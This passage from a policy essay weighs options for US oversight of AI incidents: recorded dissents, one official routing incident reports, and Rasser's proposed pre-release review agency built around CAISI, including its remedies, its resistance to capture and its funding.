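Recording dissents can also make officials more cautious about disagreeing, or lead them to object just to protect themselves. Sending the dissents in confidence to congressional committees and an inspector general would reduce that caution. Self-protective objections are harder to prevent, though the record will soon show if an official objects to everything.

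### One named official

The Medicare case shows that a single responsible person could help most with passing on incident reports. If one official had been required to receive every report of an AI incident and send it to a fixed list of agencies within a day, that official could have told the AI Safety Institute on 11 September, eight days before it heard. Naval Reactors similarly makes one person responsible, but its director also controls the design of the reactors.

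Giving one person the power to withdraw models is riskier. That official might be wrong or have political motives, and no colleague could stop the decision. The expected-cost example suggests accepting that risk for a few days at most, until others can review the decision. Passing on reports needs no such limit, since an unnecessary message to another agency does little harm.

### A statutory review agency

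Rasser would combine several of these ideas in a new agency built around CAISI, with a 30-day review of models before release. The agency would also have milder remedies than a shutdown. It might require a repair and monitoring for a narrow bypass, and limit who could use the model for a more serious risk. These remedies might have kept Fable online for most of its customers in June.

Companies would object to another requirement before release. Rasser expects the review to run mostly alongside the tests that developers already do, and he argues that developers can plan for a scheduled month of review but not for a sudden worldwide shutdown. His argument is convincing for the largest companies, but small developers have fewer staff and may find it harder to handle the review and their own tests at the same time.

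The fear that the industry would come to control the agency is more serious. Rasser proposes fixed and staggered terms for its leaders, limits on moving between the agency and the companies, several competing outside evaluators, and money from Congress instead of fees. His claim that the risk of capture would be "strictly less" than under the present system goes too far, because a permanent agency would also give companies a permanent target to influence slowly through evaluators and job offers. Fixed terms protect the agency's leaders only if the president cannot dismiss them early, as the White House did with CAISI's director.

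Money may be the bigger obstacle. Rasser cites proposals to give CAISI $84 million to $100 million a year. A bill before the House Science Committee would raise its funding to only $20 million, the most that House rules allowed, according to Transformer. The bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department, because Commerce's duty to promote growth could conflict with safety.

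A new agency would not end joint decisions either. Rasser's plan sends the gravest threats to "interagency escalation", so the departments would still have to settle the hardest cases among themselves. They would at least start from a written technical finding by an agency that had tested the model. Commerce did not give Anthropic or Congress such a finding in June.
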